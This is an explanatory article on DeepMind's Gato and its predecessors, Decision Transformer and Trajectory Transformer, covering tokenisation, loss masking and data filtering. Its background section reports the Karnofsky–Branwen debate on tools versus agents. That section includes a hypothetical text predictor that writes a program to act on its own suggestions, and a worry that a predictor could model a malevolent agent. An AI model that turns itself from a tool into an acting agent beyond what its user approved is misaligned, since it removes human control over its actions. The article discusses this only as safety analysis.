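# DeepMind's Gato: training one sequence model to act across many tasks

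## Background: predictors, policies and the difference between a tool and an agent

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, made public on 12 May 2022. It was small compared with the language models of the time. It had 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights), while GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, had 175 billion. Gato drew attention for its range. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Generalist Agent* that one network with one set of weights could play Atari video games, caption photographs, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Some commentators saw it as a step toward artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full breadth of human abilities. Others questioned the point of building a system that was mediocre at so many tasks.

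DeepMind trained Gato to predict the next item in a sequence, as one trains a language model, rather than by trial and error. Unlike a language model's training text, most of the sequences were recordings of other programs playing games and moving robots. This makes Gato an awkward case in an old AI safety argument about whether a machine that only predicts is safer than one that acts. A toy game can introduce the few concepts needed to understand both the training method and the argument.

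### A game with two buttons

A simple game uses a machine with a lamp and two buttons. The lamp lights up green or red at random, and the player presses left or right. Pressing left on green or right on red earns a point, and any other press earns nothing. A game lasts four presses.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action, given what the player has observed so far. For example, a policy might press left with probability 0.9 when the lamp is green and 0.2 when it is red. A *trajectory* is the chronological record of one game, such as green, left, 1 point; red, left, 0; red, right, 1; green, left, 1. Its *return* is the sum of the points, here 3. The *return-to-go* is the sum from a given step onward, so from the third press it is 2. The example policy averages 0.9 points per green lamp and 0.8 per red one, or 3.4 a game. A player who tossed a coin would average 2, and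 a perfect player would score 4.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) finds a good policy by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the loop that the standard methods share: the learner observes the current state, selects an action, then observes the next state and a reward. Over many rounds it shifts its policy toward whatever raised the return. The quantity it tries to raise, as *Offline Behavior Distillation* (2024) defines it, is

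J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over games played with that policy, and γ is a number usually close to 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. A learner at the two-button machine would start by pressing more or less at random and drift toward right under red, because that pays.

Trial and error is slow, and with a robot arm it can be expensive. *Offline RL* avoids it by learning a good policy from a fixed set of trajectories that an earlier player produced. *Behaviour cloning* is simpler. It ignores the rewards and learns to predict which action the recorded player took in each situation. Researchers often class cloning as the most basic kind of offline RL, but whether a method uses the rewards greatly affects the policy it learns.

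Suppose the store holds a thousand games, half played by an expert who always presses the correct button for the colour and half by a lazy player who always presses left. Both players pressed left under green, but under red the presses split evenly between left and right. A cloned policy that looks only at the lamp will reproduce that split and average 3 points a game, compared with 4 for the expert and 2 for the lazy player. Offline RL also uses the recorded points. Under red, only pressing right scored, so the learner learns to press right and scores 4.

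This has limits. If the store held only the lazy player's games, it would contain no presses of the right button, and no method could learn from it what reward that button gives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a closely related problem as the main bottleneck for current offline methods, which is that the finished policy meets situations the data did not cover. Cloning has the advantage of being ordinary supervised learning, in which every example comes with its correct answer. *Offline Behavior Distillation* says that cloning converges faster for this reason, but copes only with high-quality data. That limitation may be acceptable when there are good experts to copy.

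The trajectories can be written as one long string of *tokens*, the items in the sequence that a model reads or writes. In a language model, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. *Next-token prediction* means training a model to give high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the recorded press was "left" and the model gave "left" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so the penalty is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

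That recipe is the same whatever the tokens stand for. Training on web pages produces a language model, and training on trajectories, with the penalty counted only on the actions, is behaviour cloning. Decision Transformer had already used this approach by 2021, and it also fed the return into the sequence.

Gato and GPT-3 are both *transformers*. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, uses a mechanism called *attention* to compute how much each earlier token should count at each position, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its *context window* is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Gato's was 1,024. At three tokens per press (lamp, button, points), that would hold 85 complete games on the two-button machine, but far less of a video game, because one screen takes up many tokens.

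In the mixed store of expert and lazy games, only the expert ever presses right when the lamp is red. Once a game includes such a press, a cloned policy that takes in the whole game so far will give right a probability near 1 at the next red lamp. The same weights can therefore produce an expert's presses or a lazy player's, depending on what is in the context window. People who use such models exploit this by *prompting*, which means placing suitable text or a demonstration at the start of the sequence.

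*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a small set of data for a new task. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights. If the owner rewired the machine so that the colours swapped places, a few dozen games on the new wiring might be enough to update an old model.

So far the model has only output a probability for left and a probability for right. A person could read these off a screen and decide which button to push, or an engineer could wire the computer to the buttons.

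### Karnofsky's tools and Branwen's reply

The best-known case for keeping the person in place is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), published on 11 May 2012, ten years before Gato. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people had asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines. The institute expected such a machine to pursue a fixed measure of success, a "utility function", with overwhelming power, and concluded that the outcome depended entirely on getting that function right. Karnofsky questioned the institute's assumption that the machine would pursue any goal at all.

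Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user takes it, changes the settings or ignores it. He described both tools and agents as first calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, while an agent executes A. Programmers can build a tool wherever they can separate the calculating from the executing, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive its user, since neither of its steps involves maximising anything in the world. He claimed only that tools were much safer than agents, not that they were harmless, and he hoped that a very capable tool would help people work out how to build a safe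 agent later.

He also distinguished this from an "oracle", a machine with goals of its own that its keepers confine and question. A tool in his sense needs no confinement because it has no such goals.

Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that a good calculation may need more data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that the program could work from a fixed set of data and recommend what else to collect. Another was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He granted that they might, and said the remedy would then be security measures against reckless builders. A short post called *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes full use of the available resources, including the AI itself. A sufficiently good planner might therefore recommend that it be made an agent. The user could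 refuse, but would have a reason to accept if the advice were sound.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the fuller rebuttal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first posted in 2016. Half of the essay is about economics. Branwen argues that people would rather arrive without driving than get excellent directions, and that a person who must approve each step limits speed. If human oversight takes up half the time of each decision in a high-frequency trading system, faster software can at most double the system's speed. The historical example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by the humans' own mistakes, some as trivial as a click on the wrong square.

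In the other half of the essay, Branwen makes the bolder claim that agents will also be more intelligent. The short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and merely report, so the best agent can do whatever the best tool does, and more where action helps. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is useless. The evidence includes networks that choose which part of an image to process, which examples to train on, or which experiment to run next.

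Much of that evidence does not bear on Karnofsky's distinction. A network that "chooses" where to direct its attention inside a calculation and then prints a route for a human driver is still a tool by his definition. Branwen's argument is stronger when a system's actions affect the world and produce new data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting the moves in recorded human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. The essay gives a reason that applies to any system trained on recordings. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the data never include the positions that follow those mistakes, and a system that only imitates has no examples to guide it if it reaches one.

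Branwen also disputes the Google Maps example. Google probably runs constant experiments on its users, the directions change the traffic that the program then measures, and the company profits from use. Branwen suggests that these together amount to an agent with a hidden reward. This is a fair point about the company and its product as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether the route-finding program would be an agent if run alone.

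Branwen had the stronger argument on the economics. Karnofsky had conceded that people might prefer agents and had replied that this would be unwise, but people could still choose them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled having guessed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry about the risks, and that the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of those reasons. He had since concluded that no field of experts had really studied the risks. He had changed his mind about the experts, but he did not argue there that tools were unworkable. The proposal still has defenders. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay from 2025, calls for AI to remain "a human tool".

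### Text predictors before Gato

By early 2022 the most impressive AI systems open to the public were text predictors, and to many people they looked like tools. GPT-3 produced text for a person to read. It had learned from a fixed body of text, with no reward to maximise and no environment to act in, and it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay posted in April 2022, opens with a fair list of reasons to see an imaginary successor the same way: the model has no wants, makes no long plans, and has no preference for the real world over a fictional one. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had given this view a theoretical basis in 2020. In *AGI safety from first principles* he divided agency into six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, choosing by consequences, concern for large scales, coherence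 and flexibility. He could imagine language models that answered questions no human could while having none of the six, because he thought agency "won't arise without selection for it". He added that economic pressure would favour training methods that did select for it.

There were also doubts that a predictor would stay harmless. The April essay then tells a story in which the user asks the harmless model for a better way to get paperclips, and it prints a short program that would query the model for ideas and carry them out. The user declines to run it. In January 2022, Scott Alexander imagined an infinitely good version of GPT on his blog Astral Codex Ten and asked what would happen if someone prompted it to continue a list of a malevolent agent's actions. To do so correctly, he reasoned, it would have to contain an accurate model of that agent, lacking only a connection to an output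 device. Branwen later added to the essay on tools that the worry about an agent turning up inside a predictor had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 showed how well prediction alone could imitate agents.

These were arguments about text, and mostly about systems that nobody had built. GPT-3 also fitted Karnofsky's scheme less neatly than its reputation suggested, because both his tool and his agent begin by calculating which action would maximise something, while a predictor calculates only what is likely to come next. This mismatch hardly mattered when the output was text, because a person still had to act on it. Gato's training data consisted largely of recorded actions, and when it ran, its predictions were sent directly to the game console or the robot arm. This raised the question of whether a system trained only to predict is still a tool when it predicts an agent's next action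 and that prediction is carried out.

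## Treating behaviour as a sequence: Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer

Behaviour cloning fell short on the two-button machine because it ignored the recorded points. Offline RL uses them, but the usual method is very different from next-token prediction. It trains a network to estimate the *value* of each action, meaning the return that would follow it, and corrects each estimate using the network's own estimate for the next step. An error in one estimate can then spread to others, and a learner limited to recorded games cannot discover the error by playing more. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method of this type in 2021, guards against this problem by keeping its estimates low for actions that the data do not support.

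In June 2021 two research groups showed that a model could be trained much like a language model and still use rewards. Decision Transformer takes a desired return as part of its prompt. Trajectory Transformer predicts rewards along with everything else, and a search program then looks for sequences with high total reward. Reed and colleagues name both as the closest to Gato's architecture.

### The return as an instruction

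The idea of giving the network the reward as an input, rather than having it predict the reward, came slightly earlier. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving a network commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any recorded stretch of play correctly obeys the command for the reward it earned in the time it took, so ordinary supervised learning is enough. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version and illustrated it with a toy world. In the starting state, action A earns 2 points but leads to a step that loses 1, while action B earns 1 point and ends the game, so the agent should choose B if commanded to get 1 point in one step and A if commanded to get 1 point in two. Their agent kept playing as it learned, with commands set at or somewhat above the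 average of its best past returns.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, combined the idea with a fixed store of trajectories and a GPT-style transformer. They write a trajectory as

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is the state the player observes, a is the action and R̂ is the return-to-go. The sample game from the two-button machine becomes 3, green, left; 2, red, left; 2, red, right; 1, green, left. A reward arrives only after the action that earned it, so it is no guide to choosing that action. The return-to-go stands before the action in the sequence. During training this is no problem, because the game is over and the record shows what the player went on to earn.

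The model receives three tokens for each of the last few steps and learns to predict only the actions. The penalty is the negative logarithm described earlier for button presses, and the squared difference from the recorded value for continuous quantities such as joint torques. Chen and colleagues found that training the model to predict states and returns as well did not improve its play.

At run time, no record supplies the return-to-go, so the user chooses a target. The model outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the model outputs the next action. This repeats until the game ends.

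Suppose the user of the two-button machine sets the target to 4 and the first lamp is red. The lazy player always misses a point when the lamp is red, so it cannot score 4 in such a game. Every matching record therefore comes from the expert, and the model presses the right button. It earns a point, which lowers the target to 3 with three presses left. At the next red lamp, only the expert's games match again. The model finishes with 4, whereas plain cloning scored 3 from the same data. If the target is 2 and the first lamp is red, only the lazy player's games match, so the model presses the left button.

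The model predicts what a player who was about to earn a given amount of reward would do next, rather than searching for the best action. The user enters that amount, which replaces the maximising step that Karnofsky's tools and agents share.

In the tasks Chen and colleagues tried, the return the model achieved rose and fell with the target it was given, and in Pong and two simulated-robot tasks the two matched almost exactly. Choosing a good target took some judgement. The researchers used roughly the highest return in the data for Breakout and about five times the highest for Qbert. For one of the simulated robots, they used half of an expert's score because that worked better than the full score.

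### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce the method with a puzzle that has no expert demonstrations to learn from. The player follows arrows between the nodes of a fixed graph and tries to reach a goal node quickly. The player loses a point for each step taken before reaching the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining. The training data were 1,000 ten-step random walks on a 20-node graph.

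In a smaller example, one random walk goes from A to B to C to the goal, with returns-to-go of −3, −2 and −1. Another goes from D to B to the goal, with returns-to-go of −2 and −1. A model trained on both and placed at A moves to B, because that is the only move from A in its data. From B, the data contain one path through C, with a return-to-go of −2, and one straight to the goal, with −1. If the model chooses the higher return, it goes straight to the goal and completes a path, A to B to the goal, that appears in neither walk. Researchers call this *stitching*.

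Everything depends on picking the return afresh at B. The ordinary run-time loop would start at A with −3, subtract the reward of −1, and arrive at B with a target of −2, which points to C. For this example, Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict returns as well as actions. At each node they multiplied the model's probability of finishing in k steps by

(11 − k)¹⁰

which gives a one-step finish about 2.9 times the weight of a two-step finish. This pulls the model toward short paths without letting it pick a return that it considers next to impossible from that node.

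The resulting paths were much shorter than the random walks and close to the shortest possible. *Decision Transformer* calls them optimal in its introduction but, more cautiously, describes them in its appendix as closely matching optimal performance. About 16% of the generated paths combined segments in new ways. The rest were already in the data, so on this small graph the model was mostly retrieving good routes that the random walks had happened to include. The main experiments did not use the weighting trick, so the example is weaker evidence for the version of Decision Transformer tested there.

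### Atari, simulated robots and a locked door

For Atari, Chen and colleagues used the DQN-replay data, which record what an earlier RL agent observed while learning each game. They kept 500,000 of the 50 million steps, or 1%, and trained three models per game with different random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer. They took the CQL scores from earlier publications. The cloning model was the same transformer without the return as an input.

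| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The results are mixed. Decision Transformer led CQL by 56 points in Breakout, but the scores of its three models had a spread of 97.5. In Qbert, CQL scored nearly seven times as much, and no method did well in Seaquest. The comparison with cloning is more informative about return conditioning because both use the same network. Adding the return nearly doubled the average score in Breakout, helped somewhat in Pong, and made little difference in the other two games.

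Performance also depended on the history in the context window. When the model received only the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier moves help the model identify which policy it is continuing, just as a right press under red did in the two-button machine example.

The second set of tests came from D4RL, a public collection of data for offline RL, and used three simulated bodies: a half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each has a "medium" dataset, from a policy about a third as good as an expert; a "medium-replay" dataset, recorded while an agent was training up to that level; and a "medium-expert" dataset, which combines the medium data with data from an expert. On a scale where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine combinations, against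 63.9 for CQL. The published table gives behaviour cloning an average of 46.4, but its nine scores average 47.7. Including three further tests brings the average to 46.4, so the table seems to have the two averages swapped.

Decision Transformer's lead over CQL did not last. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021), which introduced Trajectory Transformer, compared the same Decision Transformer scores with newer CQL results that averaged 77.6. Most of CQL's gain came on the medium-replay data, where its hopper score rose from 48.6 to 95.0 and its walker score from 26.7 to 77.2.

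Return conditioning had a clearer advantage when rewards came late. Chen and colleagues altered the hopper data so that the whole return arrived at the final step. On the medium-expert data, Decision Transformer scored 107.3, against 107.6 with the normal rewards, while CQL dropped from 111.0 to 9.0. A value-based learner has to pass the final reward back through its estimates one step at a time, whereas the return-to-go puts the same information next to the first action.

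They also built a small game with three rooms, where the player earns a point for reaching the door in the last room only if they picked up the key in the first. After training on 10,000 games of random moves, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, CQL 13.3% and plain cloning 1.6%. Cloning only the successful games did just as well as Decision Transformer, which raises the question of how much the return token adds beyond discarding bad data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) examine that question in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They also note that later studies found Decision Transformer has trouble with stitching and in environments where outcomes depend on chance.

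Researchers are still revising how Decision Transformer is conditioned on returns. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that only the latest return-to-go should matter, because the difference between any two successive ones is a reward already received. They removed the returns from the sequence and used the latest one to adjust the network's output just before it predicts the action. The average score over the nine D4RL tests rose from about 75 to 83. They attribute the gain to removing the old returns, but when they only hid those returns from the original model, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. The gain therefore probably owes more to the new way of feeding in the latest return.

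### Predicting the world and searching it

Janner and colleagues trained Trajectory Transformer to predict all the states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go in a trajectory. It gives every number its own token, whereas Decision Transformer turns a whole observation into one token. A body with 11 sensor readings and 3 motors therefore takes up 16 tokens per step in Trajectory Transformer, including one for the reward and one for the return-to-go.

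A token has to come from a finite list, so each number goes into one of 100 bins. If a joint angle runs from −1 to 1, equal-width bins each cover 0.02, and an angle of 0.437 falls in the bin from 0.42 to 0.44. Bins can instead hold equal shares of the training data, which makes them narrow where the data are dense. The choice made a large difference in one of the nine D4RL tests, on the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, where the score was 40.8 with equal-width bins and 95.0 with equal-share bins. Speeds in that data varied so widely that equal-width bins were too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements.

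Because Trajectory Transformer predicts states, it can extend a trajectory from its own predictions, much as a language model continues a paragraph. Janner and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid. After 100 steps the predicted motion still looked the same as the real motion, while a standard model of the body's physics went wrong within a few dozen steps. A version that used only one step of history did about as well, so long memory was not the main reason for the improvement. Memory became important when the researchers hid half of the sensor readings at random.

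To choose an action, the program uses *beam search*, a technique borrowed from language processing. It extends each candidate sequence with next steps to which the model assigns high probability. It then ranks the sequences by the rewards predicted so far plus the predicted return-to-go, and keeps the best 256 in the default settings. After looking 15 steps ahead, it carries out the first action of the top sequence, observes the result and starts again. On the two-button machine under a red lamp, the model would rate left and right as equally likely but predict a point only for right, so the search would choose right.

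Limiting the search to likely actions guards against errors in the model's reward predictions. An unrestricted search would tend to find actions whose reward the model overestimates, and these are usually actions the data never covered.

Changing a fairly small piece of code around the same trained network can make the system imitate or pursue a goal instead of maximising reward. Ranking sequences by probability instead of reward produces imitation, which on expert data scored 104% of the expert's return for the hopper and 109% for the walker. Placing a desired final state at the start of the sequence makes the model head for that state, and it reached 94% of the goals in a test with mazes that were new to it. When the search ranks sequences by reward, the system has the maximising step that Decision Transformer lacks.

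On the D4RL average, Trajectory Transformer scored 78.9 with equal-share bins and 72.6 with equal-width bins. The higher score is only 1.3 points above CQL's newer one, so planning made the method about as good as the best value-based learning, but not clearly better. Scores differed more in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged body must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the end. There may be no recorded run that covers the whole route, so success requires stitching together parts of different runs. Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 there, hardly better than cloning at 10.9, and scored zero in all four of the larger-maze tests. Trajectory Transformer had the best average, 84.0, but for this task Janner and colleagues replaced its predicted return-to-go with value estimates from an offline RL method, the kind of learning that sequence prediction was supposed to make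 unnecessary. That method scored 63.2 on its own.

Planning could also take several seconds per action with a long context window, which is too slow to control most physical machines in real time.

### One task or many

Reed and colleagues point out that both 2021 systems used the same architecture across tasks but trained separate weights for each. A model trained on the hopper could not control the half-cheetah, and a model trained on either one could not play Pong.

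Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) removed part of that limit in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, which appeared in the same month as Gato. They trained one network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games, with data that ranged from beginners' play to experts'. Because a suitable target return differs from game to game, they had the model predict plausible returns at each moment and favoured high ones, as in the shortest-path example. The model reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games, but models trained on a single game still did better.

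Gato covers a wider range of tasks than Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer, and it does not use a target return. It relies instead on training data from good players and on a demonstration in its prompt.

| Model | What it predicts | What it is conditioned on | Does it plan? | One set of weights for many tasks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | Actions | A target return set by the user, plus recent states and actions | No | No |
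| Trajectory Transformer | States, actions, rewards and returns-to-go | Recent steps, and optionally a goal state | Yes, by beam search | No |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Returns, actions and rewards | Recent game frames and a high return that the model generates | No | Yes, 41 Atari games |
| Gato | Text and actions | A prompt, usually a demonstration, plus recent observations and actions | No | Yes, 604 tasks of many kinds |

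## How Gato turns text, images and actions into one training sequence

Gato's training data mixed web pages, photographs, game screens and joint angles. Reed and colleagues converted all of it into flat sequences of tokens that a single transformer could process, whereas a network for a single body can be designed around that body's sensors and motors. They note that the data can be converted in endless ways, and they report the method that worked best at Gato's size.

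### From raw data to tokens

SentencePiece, a standard program, splits text into word pieces from a fixed list of 32,000, numbered 0 to 31,999. Whole-number values, such as the button pressed in an Atari game, keep their own numbers, from 0 to 1,023. Because the two ranges overlap, token 3 can stand for a word piece in one sequence and a joystick direction in another, and the network has to infer which from context.

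Continuous values, such as joint angles, need more work because they vary so much in scale. An angle may never exceed 3, while another sensor's readings run into the hundreds. Gato squeezes each observed value x with a formula that DeepMind had earlier used for audio, known as mu-law encoding:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(100·256 + 1)

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x, and the constant 256 sets the largest value the formula can represent. The program moves any result outside the range from −1 to 1 to the nearer end. It then divides that range into 1,024 bins of equal width and adds 32,000 to the bin number, so that these tokens don't overlap with text tokens.

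Take an observation of 1.0. The top of the fraction is log 101, or about 4.615, and the bottom is log 25,601, or about 10.150, which gives 0.455. That point lies 72.7% of the way from −1 to 1, in bin 744, so the observation becomes token 32,744. An observation of 0.01 lands in bin 546 and one of 100 in bin 976. The bins are fine near zero and coarse far from it: about 0.0002 wide at zero, 0.02 wide at 1 and 2 wide at 100. In effect, the encoding keeps a roughly constant percentage accuracy over most of the range. (The paper's main text could be read as exempting observations that already lie between −1 and 1, but its appendix applies the formula to all of them.)

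Gato does not apply the formula to actions, because every environment in the data already defines them between −1 and 1. Each bin is then about 0.002 wide, a tenth of the width that Trajectory Transformer's 100 bins would have over the same range. A torque of 0.437 falls in bin 735 and becomes token 32,735.

Builders of robot models have largely stopped encoding actions as bins. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that bins let designers reuse a language model's output layer unchanged, but handle fast, dexterous movement poorly and are slow to generate. Leading systems now use flow matching by default, which generates a smooth stretch of motion as continuous numbers.

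Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and lists them from left to right and top to bottom. It rescales the pixel values in each patch and passes the patch on as a block of numbers, without converting it to integers.

### The order of a sequence

Each step of a recorded game or robot run contributes its observations first, then a separator token, then the actions. If an observation includes text, images and sensor readings, they always come in the same order. A recording of T steps therefore has

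L = T · (k + m + n + 1 + A)

tokens, where k, m and n count the tokens for text, image patches and readings, the 1 is the separator, and A counts the tokens for the action. Rewards do not appear. On the two-button machine, the sequence would run: green, separator, left, red, separator, right.

Images use up the context window quickly. An 80-by-64-pixel image, the example in Reed and colleagues' appendix, makes 20 patches. A game with screens of that size and one button press per step would need 22 tokens a step, so the 1,024-token window would hold 46 steps. *Gato's Generalisation*, a critical reading of the paper posted on the Alignment Forum, similarly estimates perhaps 50 frames for Atari. The robot arm has two cameras with larger images. Dividing the number of tokens in its dataset by the number of steps recorded gives about 157 tokens a step, so the window holds between six and seven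 steps, or about a third of a second at 20 steps a second.

Gato gives every image patch and every reading its own token, which limits how many timesteps fit in its context window. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues describe JAT, an open model inspired by Gato, in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024). JAT encodes each observation as a single vector and each action as another. They calculate that this makes the window, measured in timesteps, 19 times longer than Gato's for Atari and more than 25 times longer for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

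Gato converts each token into a vector of 2,048 numbers before the transformer processes it. For text, readings and actions, Gato looks up the vector in a table that it learns during training. For image patches, it computes the vector with a small convolutional network.

Gato then adds further learned vectors to encode position. A pair of vectors encodes each patch's location in its image, as fractions of the height and width. Another vector encodes a token's place within its time step, so the third sensor reading gets the same vector at every step. All action tokens share one vector, whichever motor they belong to.

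### What the loss counts

Gato's training adds a switch, or *mask*, to the negative-logarithm penalty described earlier:

loss = − Σ m(b, l) · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position l in every sequence b of a training batch. The mask m is 1 if the token is text or an action from the recording, and 0 otherwise. In the two-button game, training penalises the model for poor guesses at "left" or "right" but not at the lamp's next colour.

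Gato therefore learns nothing directly about what its actions lead to. It uses camera images and joint angles to predict the next action, but it isn't trained to predict the next image or angle. The only observations that count toward the loss are text, such as written instructions. Because Gato doesn't predict images and readings, it cannot search ahead as Trajectory Transformer did. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to show its user what an action would probably lead to, but Gato isn't trained to produce such an output.

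Reed and colleagues describe predicting the other observations as a possible future direction but do not test it. Images posed a practical obstacle because Gato does not give image patches token numbers from a finite list, so the model has no set of values to assign probabilities to. Sensor readings do have token numbers, so the same loss could have covered them.

Two later groups ran the missing test. Gallouédec and colleagues trained JAT on six tasks with a combined loss,

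κ · (observation loss) + (1 − κ) · (action loss)

and varied κ. With κ at zero, which is Gato's choice, the model reached 94.5% of the expert score. With κ at 0.005 it reached 99.1%, and with κ at 0.5 it did worse than without any observation loss. A little practice at predicting the world seems to have helped, while a lot of it got in the way. Six tasks that the model had nearly mastered anyway are a narrow basis for a general rule.

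DeepMind ran the other test itself. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) built a robot-arm model on Gato's architecture but replaced the patches with a separately trained image encoder. The encoder turns each picture into an 8-by-8 grid of tokens from a finite list, which gave the model image tokens it could predict. In small-scale tests on simulated block stacking, training the model to predict the image five steps later instead of the current one improved success on unfamiliar tasks by half, in relative terms. Neighbouring frames look so alike that predicting the near future is too easy to teach the model much. When the model predicted raw pixels instead of tokens, the resulting policy seemed to ignore its goal and never succeeded on the unfamiliar tasks.

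Bousmalis and colleagues also compared the complete RoboCat recipe with one that used Gato's patch network, both at Gato's full size. The patch network did better on most families of training tasks but generally worse on tasks held out of training. Leaving observations out of the loss may therefore have reduced Gato's performance only slightly on its training tasks and more on new ones, though this comparison also changed the image encoder.

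Roboticists now distinguish models that generate future states and actions together from those that output only actions. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) reserves the term "world-action model" for the first group. Gato belongs to the second.

### The network and the training run

The transformer has 24 layers, each of which applies attention and then a further calculation at every position separately. It has 1.18 billion parameters, usually rounded to 1.2 billion. Reed and colleagues chose that size because a larger model could not have controlled a real robot in real time on their hardware. They also trained versions with 364 million and 79 million parameters for comparison.

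Recordings and documents are often far longer than 1,024 tokens, so the training program cut random 1,024-token slices from them. Each training step used a batch of 512 slices from many datasets, so one update to the weights might draw on an Atari game, a news article and a recording of a robot arm. During training, the program randomly skipped each part of each layer 10% of the time, a standard way to keep the model from relying too heavily on any one part.

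Training took a million steps, or about four days, on a 16×16 slice of TPU v3 chips, Google's processors for machine learning. Each step processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens.

### Where the recordings came from

Recordings of 596 control tasks (games, simulations and robot work) made up 85.3% of the average training batch, and eight vision and language datasets made up the other 14.7%. Counting each dataset as one task gives the paper's headline total of 604.

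That figure somewhat overstates the variety of the tasks. DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D maze world, accounts for 254 of them, and 237 of the levels that DeepMind recorded there use almost the same map. Another 110 come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that appears in the data once with sensor readings, once with camera images, and twice with randomly altered joints, sizes and densities.

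RL agents produced most of the control data. For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a specialist agent for 200 million steps with an algorithm called Muesli and recorded about 20,000 episodes during training. Agents for other domains used other algorithms. Gato's four days of training don't include any of this work. According to *Gato's Generalisation*, many of these agents needed more than 100 million steps of trial and error each, and their network designs were specific to their tasks. The agents behind the 79 Atari datasets alone trained for nearly 16 billion steps in total.

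The recordings for BabyAI, a grid world in which the player follows written instructions, came from a hand-coded program with access to information about the level that an ordinary player lacks. Gallouédec and colleagues, who used the same program, warn that a model that copies it may be unable to match its score. The model can learn that the program walked to a certain door, but it lacks the information the program used to locate that door.

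Even the real robot data came from a trained policy rather than from people. The arm's task was to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The policy was trained in simulation and then transferred to the arm, where it produced about 15,000 successful runs. Another 387,000 came from the simulator. Reed and colleagues do not say who or what produced the data for the Playroom, a virtual set of rooms full of toys and furniture. DeepMind introduced the Playroom in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) to study agents that move objects around and talk to one another.

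People wrote most of the text. MassiveText, a DeepMind collection of web pages, books, news and code, made up 6.7% of the average batch, and 43 million web pages with their images made up another 4%. The remaining six datasets, at 0.67% each, pair images with captions or with questions and answers. The training program joined five of these pairs into one sequence.

### Keeping only the good episodes

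An agent recorded while it learns produces many bad episodes. Gato's loss ignores rewards, so the model would have copied those episodes as faithfully as the good ones. Reed and colleagues therefore kept only episodes whose return was at least 80% of the *expert return*, which they define as the best average that the expert sustained over a run of consecutive episodes:

expert return = max over j of (Rⱼ + Rⱼ₊₁ + … + Rⱼ₊W₋₁) / W

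Rⱼ is the return of episode j, and W is 1,000 episodes or a tenth of all episodes, whichever is smaller. Averaging over many consecutive episodes prevents a single lucky game from determining the threshold. If an agent's best thousand games in a row averaged 400 points, every game with at least 320 points would stay in the training data.

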